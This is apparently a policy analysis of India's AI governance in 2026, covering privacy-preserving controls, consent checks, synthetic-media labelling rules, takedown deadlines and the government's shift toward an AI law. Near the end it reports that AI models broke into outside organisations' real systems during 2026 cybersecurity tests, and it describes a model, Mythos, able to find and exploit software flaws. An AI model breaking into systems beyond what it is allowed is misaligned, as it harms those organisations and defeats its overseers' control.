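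### Controls at each stage of a system's life

Sood's office divided the life of an AI system into five stages: collecting data, protecting data in use, training and assessing the model, inference (when the trained model answers a request) and agents (Werner, 2026, *India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design*). For each stage, it identified risks to privacy, security, fairness, intellectual property and safety, and proposed controls.

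At the collection stage, the main legal concern is whether the developer is allowed to have the data. Sood's office wanted to use DEPA for consent-based sharing, according to Vision IAS's *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026). The office also supported synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones, which can reduce the need for personal data.

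Data in use is harder to protect than stored data, because a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and an intruder or a dishonest employee can then read it. Homomorphic encryption, one of the tools the office promoted, lets the computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. It is much slower than ordinary computing, so it suits small calculations better than training a large model.

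For training, the office recommended differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data, usually by adding random noise. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The smaller ε is, the less an observer can learn about whether the data included a particular person. At ε = 0.1, adding one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 5 the limit is about 148, which guarantees very little. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Accuracy often falls most for small groups, because a pattern that only a few people share is hard to distinguish from a private detail about one of them.

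Sood's office acknowledged that privacy safeguards can make a model less useful or less inclusive, according to AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*. The DPDP Act requires reasonable safeguards but does not specify how much accuracy a developer should give up or set a value for ε, so someone has to choose that value before software can enforce it.

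The office also proposed machine unlearning, an attempt to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. This could matter when a person withdraws consent, since deleting the original file does not change a model already trained on it. But it is difficult to prove that a record's influence is gone from a large model without retraining the model from the beginning.

At inference, the model's output can itself cause harm. Sood's office thought that takedowns alone could not keep up with deepfakes, because people can copy and spread them quickly. It suggested provenance mechanisms, which attach cryptographic data to a file to record where it came from. For agents, which can take many steps without supervision, audit trails are the obvious control, because an investigator needs to know which system did what. The office wanted people to keep control of critical decisions, Vision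 IAS reports.

It also distinguished AI users from AI subjects and argued for specific protections for people affected by automated decisions in welfare schemes. If an official uses software to look for fraudulent claims, the official is the user, and the family whose payments stop is the subject. Most consumer protection helps the person who chose the product, which in this case is not the family.

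### Consent as a technical check

Consent is one legal duty that software can check. Suppose a lender wants to run an applicant's bank records through a credit-scoring model. Under the DPDP Act, it will generally need the applicant's informed consent. With DEPA, the applicant approves the request in an app, which creates a "consent artefact", a digitally signed record of which data the lender may have, for what purpose and for how long. The lender's system sends the artefact to the bank with its request. The bank's system checks the signature, the dates and the types of data, and releases the bank records only if all three match.

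iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* explains that the exchange fails if the artefact is missing or invalid. Indian finance already uses this approach in the Account Aggregator system, which iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* describes as the first use of DEPA. Checking before the exchange is better than auditing a year later, because the lender cannot take the records first and look for a justification afterwards.

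The check can confirm only that the applicant pressed a button, not that they understood the request or felt free to refuse it. Once the lender has the records, the bank's system cannot detect whether the lender uses them only for the loan. iSPIRT's volunteers concede that current technology may not be able to enforce in advance either limits on use or the duty to collect no more data than necessary. They think software could detect violations afterwards, which they call "challenging but doable".

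They wrote their defence in reply to Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer who had doubted in January 2025 that such tools could work for AI. They argue that a country of 1.4 billion people has too few judges and auditors to examine every harm, and that without automatic enforcement the people who cannot afford lawyers would suffer first. This is a serious argument, because a right to complain is of little use to someone who never learns that a company misused their data.

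It supports automatic detection better than automatic judgment. iSPIRT gives the example of a system that measures the demographic make-up of a training dataset and compares it with a baseline set by regulators. Software can easily make the comparison, but a regulator first has to decide which groups to count and how large a difference is unfair. iSPIRT assumes that regulators and courts have already defined such requirements, which seems optimistic in India, since the Guidelines recommend testing for bias without setting a threshold.

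### Duties that require judgment

In May 2026, MeitY was examining a further step, a "law-to-code" framework that would convert privacy and data protection provisions into software, according to KNN India's *India Explores 'Law-To-Code' Framework For AI-Era Compliance* (2026). Digital systems could then apply those provisions with minimal human intervention. Officials were worried about AI-driven cyber threats that move faster than regulators can.

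The DPDP Act is hard to translate into code because it relies on words such as "reasonable", "necessary" and "fair". The law firm AMLEGALS argues that this vagueness is useful because it lets one rule cover situations its drafters did not foresee. It also argues that a program that applies "reasonable" is applying one engineer's interpretation of the word. The firm still thinks speed is a strong argument for building the law into software, because human audits cannot keep up with systems that make thousands of decisions a second.

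everythingtmt, in *India's Foray Into Algorithmic Governance*, objects on constitutional grounds. Since the Supreme Court's *Puttaswamy* judgment on the right to privacy, the state may limit that right only by law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to it. Proportionality depends on the facts of the case, and a program applies the same rule to every case. The newsletter gives the example of an electronic lock that stays shut without a valid token even when the building is on fire. It also points out that judges publish their reasons and litigants can appeal, whereas engineers who turn a statute into code face neither check.

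The newsletter is right to separate responding to an attack from deciding someone's rights. Automatically blocking a suspicious connection is usually reversible, and a delay could be harmful. Automatically refusing a person's complaint is much harder to justify. The newsletter's claim that better engineering cannot help is too strong, though, because designers can have unusual cases sent to an official and let people challenge a result. Sending unusual cases to an official is difficult because the program must first detect them.

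Software is therefore best at enforcing conditions with a definite answer, such as whether a consent has expired or whether a file carries a label. For duties that depend on fairness or necessity, it can collect evidence, but a person should decide whether they have been met. Software also cannot supply a right that the law lacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds, using the example of a medical system called MedScan AI, that an Indian patient has no right to contest the system's classification itself, though the patient can rely on the duty to keep data accurate when a decision depends on it.

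The techno-legal approach also does not settle who is answerable when a check fails. iSPIRT proposes an "AI Chain", a shared log that records, for each use of a model, the user, the model and dataset versions, the operation, the time and the responsible operator. To protect privacy, the log would leave out the content of prompts and replies. It would help an investigator reconstruct events, which is often the hardest part of a claim involving several companies, but it would not show who was at fault. If a faulty consent check released an applicant's records, the log might identify the bank, the lender and the software supplier without showing which of them should have caught the error.

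The DPDP Act makes the data fiduciary responsible for the processing of personal data even when a contractor does it, so a company cannot avoid responsibility under the Act by blaming its compliance software. No equally clear rule covers other losses, and Tech Policy Press calls the Guidelines "conspicuously light on accountability and liability questions".

Sood's office accepted that many of the tools are immature and unstandardised and have no formal legal recognition, DT Next reports. Without that recognition, developers break no law by leaving out a recommended control and gain no certain legal protection by installing it. The techno-legal approach can make a law easier to enforce, but it still needs a law to make controls compulsory. MeitY issued such a law for one control, the marking of synthetic media, eighteen days after the white paper came out.

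### What counts as synthetic media

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) notified its amendments to the 2021 IT Rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force ten days later. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Client Alert Summary on SGI Amendments* (2026) called the timeline aggressive. MeitY seems to have hurried the drafting too. Its *Corrigenda* (2026), issued on 26 February after the rules had taken effect, corrected two places where the text cited the code of criminal procedure instead of the penal code.

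The rules regulate "synthetically generated information", which means computer-generated or computer-altered audio, images or video that appear real and depict a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for the real thing. This covers a cloned voice or a fabricated video of a minister resigning, but not an obvious cartoon or a chatbot's written answer, even if the answer is false.

The definition excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements, and educational or design work done in good faith, according to Rediff's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, deepfakes* (2026). A user can therefore correct the colours in a photograph or add subtitles without labelling the result. These exclusions are sensible, but some depend on good faith, which a platform's software can't easily assess even when it can detect that someone has altered a face.

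According to Khaitan & Co, MeitY had published a draft for comment in October 2025. Its definition of synthetic media was not limited to audio and visual material, so it could have covered ordinary text. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas describe the definition as ambiguous. The draft also required a visible label to cover at least a tenth of the image, or an audible one to fill the first tenth of a recording. In the final rules, MeitY dropped these measurements and required only a prominent label. Together with the exclusions, this made the duties on synthetic media narrower and easier to meet. The draft had not proposed the final rules' shorter removal deadlines, so the public had no formal chance to comment on the change that critics later attacked most.

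### Labels, embedded markers and declarations

Business Today (2026) reports that a service that lets people create synthetic media must label that media prominently and embed permanent metadata in it. The metadata must include, as far as technically feasible, a unique identifier that identifies the tool, and the service may not let users remove the markers. The service must also take reasonable technical measures to stop people from making unlawful material such as sexual images of children, intimate images of people who have not consented, or false documents.

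Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users, before they publish something, whether it is synthetic. The network must then use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic. A person spreading a malicious deepfake will usually lie, so in those cases the network has to rely on its own detection.

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when most uploads are genuine. Suppose a network receives ten million uploads a day and one in a hundred is synthetic. A detector that catches 95% of synthetic files and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones would find 95,000 synthetic files but also flag 198,000 genuine ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The network could have people review the flagged files, but that would be expensive. Wrong labels also do harm, because a politician could cite one to dismiss an authentic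 recording.

Embedded metadata avoids some of this guesswork because a platform can read the marker directly. But a screenshot loses ordinary metadata, and compressing or converting a file may also remove it. Someone who runs a model on their own computer may never add a marker. The requirement will probably help most with casual users of popular tools, who account for much synthetic media but perhaps not the worst of it.

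All intermediaries must now remind users of the rules at least every three months, rather than at least once a year (SCC Online, 2026). Under the government's text, an intermediary that knowingly permits synthetic content that breaks the rules, or fails to act on it, is deemed to have failed in its due diligence. It then loses safe harbour, according to an article on Mondaq. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* also describes a wider duty to detect such material proactively. This is a substantial change for services whose legal protection originally depended on their passive role.

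By late April 2026, MeitY was consulting on a stricter requirement that labels stay clearly visible for the whole duration of the content (Lepcha, 2026, *Understanding MeitY’s Emerging Framework For AI-Generated Content In India*). Under the February text, a platform could arguably comply with a caption or a notice at the start of a video, which viewers who joined late or saw a short extract would miss. A continuous mark on the picture is easier to audit and harder to lose by accident.

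The label would also cover part of the picture throughout, and global platforms might have to build a separate version of their products for India. Lepcha thinks some might instead apply the Indian standard worldwide. The proposal partly reversed MeitY's earlier retreat, since the ministry had dropped a fixed size for labels but was now considering a fixed duration.

### The three-hour deadline

The shorter deadlines apply to all content and not only to AI-generated posts, as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) points out. An order to remove a written post about a protest therefore runs on the same clock as an order to remove a deepfake. LawWeb (2026) sets out the old and new periods:

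| What starts the clock | Before | From 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual images or impersonation of the person depicted | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A complaint asking for removal of certain other prohibited material | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints from users | 15 days | 7 days |

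Speed matters because a faked intimate image or a false video released just before an election can do most of its damage within hours. Under the old deadline, a platform could leave such material up for 36 hours after a court had ordered its removal. A large company with staff in several time zones can probably meet the new deadline in a simple case, but a small Indian forum with one moderator may not be able to, particularly at night.

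Critics expect the deadline to lead to censorship. The Pioneer's *Sovereign Confusion* argues that nobody can reliably verify a complex deepfake in three hours, so platforms will install automated systems that remove anything doubtful, including satire and citizen journalism.

The prediction about incentives is plausible, but the argument about verification does not quite fit the three-hour rule. The three hours start after a court or an authorised official has decided that the content is unlawful, so the platform has to decide whether to obey, not whether a video is fake. That leaves almost no time to ask a lawyer whether an official has exceeded their powers, or to tell the person who posted the material and hear their side. The greater danger is therefore that platforms will carry out bad orders without question.

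The Pioneer's argument applies much better to the two-hour deadline. Under that deadline, a private person complains and the platform must judge the complaint before any court has examined the facts. Many cases will be obvious, such as an intimate image of the complainant, but impersonation claims can be harder. A politician might make such a claim against a parody, and the exclusions from the definition of synthetic media do not mention satire.

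The rules now state that platforms do not endanger their safe harbour by removing content in compliance with them, LawWeb explains. Given the conditions in section 79, a cautious lawyer might have worried that active moderation would do so. The clarification was needed because MeitY could not reasonably order platforms to remove material and then penalise them for complying. But it also strengthens their existing incentive to remove too much.

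The rules did not end the need for litigation. The Bombay High Court issued its order on the Gadkari deepfakes more than five months after the new deadlines took effect. One case cannot show how often platforms comply, but it suggests that a short deadline does not guarantee quick removal for someone without a court order.

### Why the rules do not reach AI developers as such

MeitY made the amendments under section 87 of the IT Act, as Chambers notes, and the duties fall on intermediaries. A company that runs a public image generator may count as an intermediary, and DSCI, an industry body for data protection, reads the rules as covering intermediaries that provide tools for synthetic content. The company's duties would then come from offering the service rather than from training the model.

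A developer that only publishes a model for others to download probably has no duty under the rules, because it never receives, stores or transmits what people make with the model. If a student downloads the model, removes any built-in watermark and makes a fake video of a teacher, the social network that hosts the video has duties under the rules, and the student may have committed an offence. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that MeitY's advisory of March 2024 had the same limit.

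The rules also leave out most risks that have little to do with realistic media. They do not require a developer to test a model before release, report a serious failure or prevent the model from helping with a cyberattack. Nor do they cover a bank's credit-scoring system or a hospital's diagnostic software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that Indian law "reaches the data layer firmly and the rest by implication".

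MeitY can add further duties for intermediaries by amending the rules again, as it proposed to do with continuous labels. Only Parliament could extend them to developers that are not intermediaries.

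## Officials begin to speak of a separate law, April to September 2026

Less than two months after the February rules took effect, MeitY set up a group whose tasks included studying whether India's laws needed to change. In June Vaishnaw said that the country needed a new law for AI, and in July Krishnan said that the government would begin drafting. When ministers spoke of legislation in October, they were continuing a change of position that had begun in June.

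### The coordinating group and its experts

MeitY created AIGEG on 13 April 2026 by an office memorandum, an internal order that needs no approval from Parliament. Vaishnaw chairs the group and Prasada is vice chair, according to MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). The other members are the PSA, the chief economic adviser, the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the secretaries for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and Krishnan, who convenes the group.

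The Guidelines had proposed to put AIGEG under the PSA, but MeitY made its own minister the chair, so the person who would introduce an AI bill also leads the discussion of whether India needs one. The group has no members from the law, home or health ministries, whose agreement he might need, or from the Reserve Bank, although MeitY told it to coordinate policy across ministries and sector regulators. An agreement within AIGEG would therefore settle less than its members' rank suggests.

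Most of the group's work has little to do with legislation. MeitY asked it to draw up a ten-year roadmap for the use of AI, assess the jobs that automation will affect, and sort AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Its legal tasks are to study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the "need for legal amendments", and to issue guidelines that hold firms accountable for complying with local laws. The Guidelines' action plan had already put an analysis of legal gaps in its first stage. On paper, MeitY was carrying out in April what its committee had recommended in November, and the memorandum did not commit it to a new statute.

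The group's advisers also seemed unlikely to push for a separate law. Krishnan chairs the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which MeitY set up on the same day. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists five other members: Ravindran, who led the drafting of the Guidelines; Rajat Moona, the director of the Indian Institute of Technology in Gandhinagar; and representatives of Nasscom, DSCI and MAIT, an association of hardware makers. Half the committee comes from industry bodies, and nobody on it represents consumers or civil-liberties groups. Nasscom had welcomed the decision against a separate law as almost exactly its own position. MeitY asked the committee to identify risks and regulatory gaps and to report on new AI capabilities. It did not ask for a draft law, though IANS's *MeitY forms tech policy panel to guide AI governance group* (2026)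 describes a role in advising on regulatory measures.

Later in April, however, senior officials said that AIGEG would probably push for a unified legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). The framework would cover developers of chatbots and of large and small language models, and would apply to every company that operates or offers AI tools in India. One official said that India had rules for internet companies but that AI "presents a different set of challenges". The officials also wanted regulatory sandboxes and clearer limits on what AI products may do.

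That was a much larger step than the memorandum described. The February rules apply to a company only if it is an intermediary, whereas this framework would apply to developers whether or not they are intermediaries, including the Indian developers the government is trying to encourage. By late July the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for building up the industry, had identified proposals for twelve large and eight small domestic language models, Nadkarni reports. But the officials in Aryan's article were anonymous, and a "legal framework" could mean amendments and rules rather than a new Act. The article is good evidence that by the end of April some people in government wanted to regulate developers, but weak evidence that ministers had agreed to do it.

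Some of the pressure came from Parliament. On 30 March the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, a cross-party body that examines MeitY's work, had presented a report on the impact of AI across the government. The report called for a comprehensive AI law, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026), though the government can reject such a recommendation.

### The statements of June and July

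Vaishnaw made the change public on 9 June, in an interview with the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI). Asked whether India would consider a dedicated AI law or keep relying on amendments to the IT Act, he called the topic very complex and said the government had done "certain things" under the Act, according to Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). But he thought there was "a requirement for a new law", because the Act dated from 2000 and AI had since created a very different world. He said the government was already talking to industry and wanted innovation to continue while citizens stayed safe.

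Vaishnaw could easily have answered the question by restating the old policy, but he did not. According to *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law* (Azdhan, 2026), the news site MediaNama described his answer as a reversal of both MeitY's position and his own 2023 reply to Parliament. Nadkarni also thought the answer seemed to contradict what the government had said before.

"Reversal" is a fair description of the change from the 2023 reply, which was unqualified. It describes the change from December 2025 less well, because the government had then ruled out a general law only "at this stage" and could consistently want one by June if circumstances had changed. Vaishnaw did not say which circumstances had changed or whether the new law would cover every sector. He was giving his own opinion, not announcing a Cabinet decision.

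On 3 July, Krishnan spoke to reporters at a cybersecurity event held by the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association. He said MeitY had used the IT rules and other existing law to deal with concerns about AI, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", The Pioneer reports. He added that he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right, and that now "it appears that the time is getting right".

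His account of the earlier policy is accurate but selective. When he promised in November 2025 to legislate if the need arose, he also said that "regulation is not the priority today", according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Focus on Innovation in AI Space, Regulate When Required*. In December he set "absolutely necessary" as the standard for a new AI law. In July he did not argue that a law had become absolutely necessary, and it is unclear from his remarks whether he had lowered the standard or thought that events had met it.

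On 3 July Krishnan had said only that officials would "start looking at it". On 9 July he said that the government would begin discussions with different groups and start drafting AI regulation, according to Nadkarni. This seems to be the first time that either man publicly committed the ministry to drafting something. "Regulation" could still mean an Act, an amendment or another set of rules under the IT Act, and Nadkarni observed that its form, scope and relationship with existing statutes remained to be seen.

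Krishnan also mentioned that ministries had sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI after the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting India hosted earlier in the year. The suggestions do not concern regulation, but they complicate the drafting because the government would be writing duties for a technology it plans to use widely itself.

In an interview with the television channel NDTV Profit, he described the intended style of regulation but not its content. "Our response has to be a well-calibrated set of rules," he said, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), published on 19 July. By "rules" he probably meant requirements in general, since he also said that "the law has to keep pace with technology". He said that AI platforms should follow safeguards but that regulation should not stifle innovation,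 and called this a fine line to tread. He added that India had exchanged notes with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that discusses AI infrastructure and access to computing power, and that designing the framework would take some time.

No one in government objects to a well-calibrated law, so the phrase rules out very little. Krishnan did not specify any duties for companies, penalties for breaching them or a body to enforce them. IANS also reported that India did not intend to copy either the European Union's comprehensive AI Act or the United States' initial lighter approach, which leaves many options between the two. Prasada's reply to Tewari ten days later was even more guarded and did not promise a bill.

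### The reasons that officials gave

Vaishnaw's main reason for a separate law was the age of the IT Act, but that cannot explain the timing. The Act was already 23 years old when he told the Lok Sabha that he was not considering an AI law, and Prasada was still relying on it in December 2025. By the summer of 2026, the only thing about the Act that might have changed was how broadly MeitY was applying it.

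A dispute with WhatsApp over its plan to let people use usernames illustrates the strain. MeitY sent the company notices raising concerns about impersonation, phishing and "digital arrest" scams, in which fraudsters pose as police. Nadkarni reports that the episode led to questions about whether the government was using safe harbour to approve products before launch. The feature was not an AI product, but the method resembles MeitY's March 2024 advisory, which tied a demand for permission to safe harbour. A ministry that wants to review risky products in advance would have a stronger basis for doing so under a power that Parliament had debated and limited.

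Deepfakes appear in nearly every news report of the June and July statements, mostly as background the reporters added. Krishnan said the existing legal framework had managed the initial concerns about AI, including deepfakes and labour-related issues (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On that view, deepfakes were a reason to keep making rules under the IT Act. Vaishnaw gave them much more weight in October.

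Krishnan's confidence may have been misplaced. That summer, MeitY sent a notice to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about paid advertisements involving child sexual abuse material. Nadkarni reports that later research found AI-generated abusive advertisements still appearing on Meta's services after the first investigation. Indian law already prohibits such material, so this was a failure of enforcement. A new Act would help only if it made companies check advertisements more carefully or gave a regulator better ways to make them do so.

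The evidence for cybersecurity as a motive is stronger. Kumar quotes Krishnan as saying that existing regulation "in AI and cybersecurity" had been adequate for the initial concerns, but that "we may need to make a new law". On the same occasion he discussed VPN companies, which route internet traffic through remote servers and often serve Indian customers without registering in India. He also said the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps that people had misused to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* adds that he confirmed an investigation into an alleged data breach at Tata Electronics that reportedly exposed details of an unreleased iPhone.

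He did not describe any of these as an AI problem. But with the VPN companies and the Chinese apps, the provider is abroad and the harm is in India, a difficulty an AI law would also face. Krishnan wanted both technical and legal solutions for VPNs, which is close to how the government talks about AI.

His other argument was about the United States. It had been "the loudest voice against AI regulation", he told NDTV Profit, but "today they're regulating access to certain frontier models", meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that India would put itself at a disadvantage by regulating alone, because by his account the country with the leading AI companies is regulating too.

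The American example, however, is a poor model for the law itself. Limiting who may use a powerful system is a security measure, closer to export control than to the safeguards for AI platforms that Krishnan had in mind. Such limits could even leave India worse off if attackers obtained a restricted model that Indian banks could not use to check their own software for flaws. India would then have as much reason to negotiate for access as to pass a law.

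### Mythos and the response to AI-enabled attacks

One AI model occupied the government for much of the spring, although Vaishnaw and Krishnan cited no particular model when they argued for a law in June and July. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for public release and let selected organisations use it for defence through Project Glasswing. The company later said that someone had gained unauthorised access to the model, according to Rediff's *Banks On Alert Over AI Security Risks* (2026). Outlook Business' *Sitharaman flags Mythos AI cyber threat, directs banks to boost defences* explains that Mythos could exploit the flaws as well as identify them.

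India's concern was that an attacker with such a tool could find weaknesses in banking software faster than the banks could repair them. On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of banks and officials of the Reserve Bank, MeitY and CERT-In, the national cyber response team. She asked the banks to take pre-emptive measures to protect their systems, customers and deposits, according to Surabhi (2026) in *Mythos impact*. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* reports that the authorities told banks to improve their monitoring and share information about threats, and that they described the risk as unprecedented but the systems as secure.

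Sitharaman said afterwards that India needed "something new, something far more versatile" to counter future threats, Outlook Business reports. She was talking about preparedness in the banking system, so she more likely meant better defences than legislation.

The regulators followed within days. On 27 April the Reserve Bank issued an advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats to all commercial banks, and it issued another to non-bank payment companies. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026) explains that attackers can use AI to speed up reconnaissance, the exploitation of flaws and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). CERT-In published a high-severity advisory at about the same time. It warned organisations, small businesses and individuals about automated searches for vulnerabilities and multi-stage attacks, according to *India's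 CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

By late May the response had moved from advice to testing. Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two of India's largest software companies, were among the firms checking sensitive financial and government applications in a secure environment for weaknesses that Mythos could exploit, according to unnamed officials cited in Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys was especially keen to develop patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software. This testing and patching was probably the most useful of the government's measures, because a patch protects a bank regardless of the attacker or the model they use.

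All these measures were aimed at the organisations that might be attacked. The government had much less influence over the developer. It approached Anthropic for answers, according to Vision IAS's *FM Sitharaman assesses Mythos risk on banking sector* (2026), but no Indian law clearly required the company to explain what its model could do or to report the unauthorised access. A minister who noticed this difference in April could well have concluded by June that India needed a law for AI developers.

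Vaishnaw attended the meeting with the banks less than seven weeks before he told PTI that India needed a new law. The anonymous officials who predicted a unified framework for AI companies also spoke in the second half of April. The evidence is circumstantial, since Vaishnaw did not mention Mythos in the interview, but the model is a better explanation for the timing than the age of the IT Act.

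Mythos is a less convincing explanation for AIGEG. MeitY created the group six days after Anthropic's announcement, but the ministry's committee had recommended such a body in November 2025, and an order involving so many senior officials was probably in preparation before 7 April.

MeitY itself linked advanced models to the law much later, in December, when it cited developments in such models to explain why the consultation paper was late, Hindustan Times reported. This suggests that frontier models had become important to the ministry's plans by the end of the year, but it does not show that they were the reason for the change in June.

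During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. These incidents were among the year's most alarming, but they came too late to have influenced the first calls for a law. Vaishnaw and Krishnan had both made theirs before Anthropic began to disclose its cases on 30 July. The incidents may have strengthened the case for a law by October, but Indian authorities do not seem to have responded to them publicly before then.

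Evidence of AI-enabled attacks within India was limited. CERT-In's April warning cited no specific incident, according to the OECD's entry. Nadkarni reports that IBM's annual study of data breaches, published in the summer, classified 26% of malicious breaches in India as AI-generated and put the average cost of a breach at a record 255 million rupees, up 15.9% in a year. Attackers rarely reveal which tools they used, so the 26% must depend partly on judgment, and IBM sells security products. Only 32% of the Indian organisations surveyed used AI and automation extensively in their own security. Their breaches cost an average of 213 million rupees, against 316 million for the rest. This does not prove that automation saved the money, because companies that buy it may be better run in other ways.

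It is also unclear how much the framework officials described in April would have helped against Mythos. It would have applied to companies that operate or offer AI tools in India. Anthropic offers other Claude models there, so the framework would presumably have covered the company, but a duty attached to products on the Indian market might not reach a model withheld from the public. A law could still require developers to notify the government about dangerous capabilities or a serious breach, but it could do little about a criminal abroad using a stolen or freely downloadable model. The banks would need the same patches with or without it.

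### No draft or timetable before October

The April advisories added to a growing collection of separate measures. By 1 July, AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) ran to 21 pages, with sections on MeitY, the Competition Commission, SEBI, the Reserve Bank and CERT-In, and another for court decisions and everything else. Nadkarni thought a central law might bring some structure to these principles, institutions and sector requirements. That is a good argument for coordination, but a new Act that left all the existing measures in place would add one more to them.

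The government does not appear to have announced a drafting group, a timetable or a text for the law before October. AIGEG and its expert committee could advise on gaps, but MeitY had not told either to write a bill. Krishnan said on 9 July that drafting would begin, but did not say who would do it. The week before, he had declined to give a date, and ten days later he warned that the work would take time.

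Vaishnaw's words in October suggest that little was ready. On 8 October he said "I will request the department" to produce a consultation paper focused on regulation and safety, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He would be unlikely to put it that way if the paper were already written. Officials may have been working privately on a draft since July, but a ministry with a finished bill would more likely have published it for comment.

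## What the government said in October 2026

Vaishnaw made his two October statements on AI legislation at a report launch and a television channel's conference. A minister's promise in Parliament is harder to drop, because a committee in each house tracks such promises and pursues those not kept, while nobody formally follows up promises made at events like these. Some news reports summarised the speeches in stronger terms than the words they quoted, so his quoted words are the best guide to what he promised.

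### A consultation paper within a month

On 8 October Vaishnaw spoke at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI. He said it was time for India to have a regulatory framework for AI and promised a consultation paper within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Aryan (2026), in *India's AI Regulation*, gives the deadline as 30 days, which would have been 7 November.

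The paper would focus on safety in the use of AI, which Vaishnaw called "the most important point". Deepfakes would be another major subject. He described them as a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and said they were improving so quickly that people found it increasingly hard to tell them from genuine recordings. The paper would also cover cybersecurity, other harm to users, psychological disorders, skills, and how to ensure that no section of society is left behind.

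The list is broad for a paper about regulation, and some of it hardly needs a law. Teaching people new skills requires money and training programmes more than duties on AI companies. Deepfakes require binding duties, but the February rules had already imposed some on online platforms.

Of the subjects Vaishnaw raised, psychological harm was the least covered by existing law. He may have meant chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions, or people who become dependent on an AI companion. The February rules do not cover written conversations, even harmful ones. A duty to recognise a user in distress would have to fall on the company that runs the chatbot, and in July the government could not say whether such a company is an intermediary. Psychological harm is therefore a better argument for a new statute than deepfakes are, although Vaishnaw seems to have said much less about it.

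He said the government had "always maintained" that AI cannot be regulated by law alone and that India needed a techno-legal solution. "Always" is an exaggeration, because in April 2023 he told Parliament that he was not considering a law at all, and the government seems to have adopted the term "techno-legal" only in early 2025. The remark suggests that the paper will include technical measures such as labels and consent checks. It would also let him accept a fairly limited law if officials and companies decided that software could do most of the regulating.

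"The industry has to take the primary responsibility," he said, listing cybersecurity, safety, user harm, psychological disorders and deepfakes among the main concerns. He could have meant that a statute should make companies legally responsible, so that a regulator could fine them and people they had harmed could claim compensation. Or he could have meant that companies should take responsibility voluntarily, as the Guidelines already asked them to. IANS reports that he also spoke of bringing stakeholders on board, which sounds closer to the voluntary approach, though a minister preparing a strict law might well say the same.

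It is also unclear which companies he meant. Suppose a fraudster clones a man's voice with a downloaded model, sends the recording to the man's mother through a messaging app and persuades her to transfer her savings. The model's developer, the messaging service and the bank might each have prevented the fraud, and each could argue that one of the others was primarily responsible. The Guidelines had left the division of liability for later, and Vaishnaw did not take it further in October.

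### Computing power and government contracts

Vaishnaw was much more specific at the same event about the computing capacity the government would buy. The government had invited proposals for a five-year supply agreement. "Our demand estimate is for 10,000 GPUs," he said, referring to graphics processors, and the first tender would be for 5,000.

Aryan describes the arrangement as a government guarantee that the processors will be used for up to five years. This should make it easier for a data-centre operator to borrow money to buy the chips. MeitY's committee had counted more than 38,000 subsidised processors in November 2025, so another 10,000 would be a substantial addition. India was also exploring processors of its own, particularly for running trained models.

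The government also planned to change how it buys AI systems. It would first approve a panel of companies and start-ups, and only those on the panel could bid when a central or state department wanted a system. Aryan links this arrangement to ensuring that departments use AI safely and for defined purposes.

The government could use the panel to impose binding safety requirements without waiting for an Act of Parliament. It could refuse to admit a company that would not test its system or report serious failures, and it could write the same duties into each contract. It is unclear whether the government will set such conditions. They would bind only its own suppliers, so they would not help someone wrongly refused by a private insurer's software.

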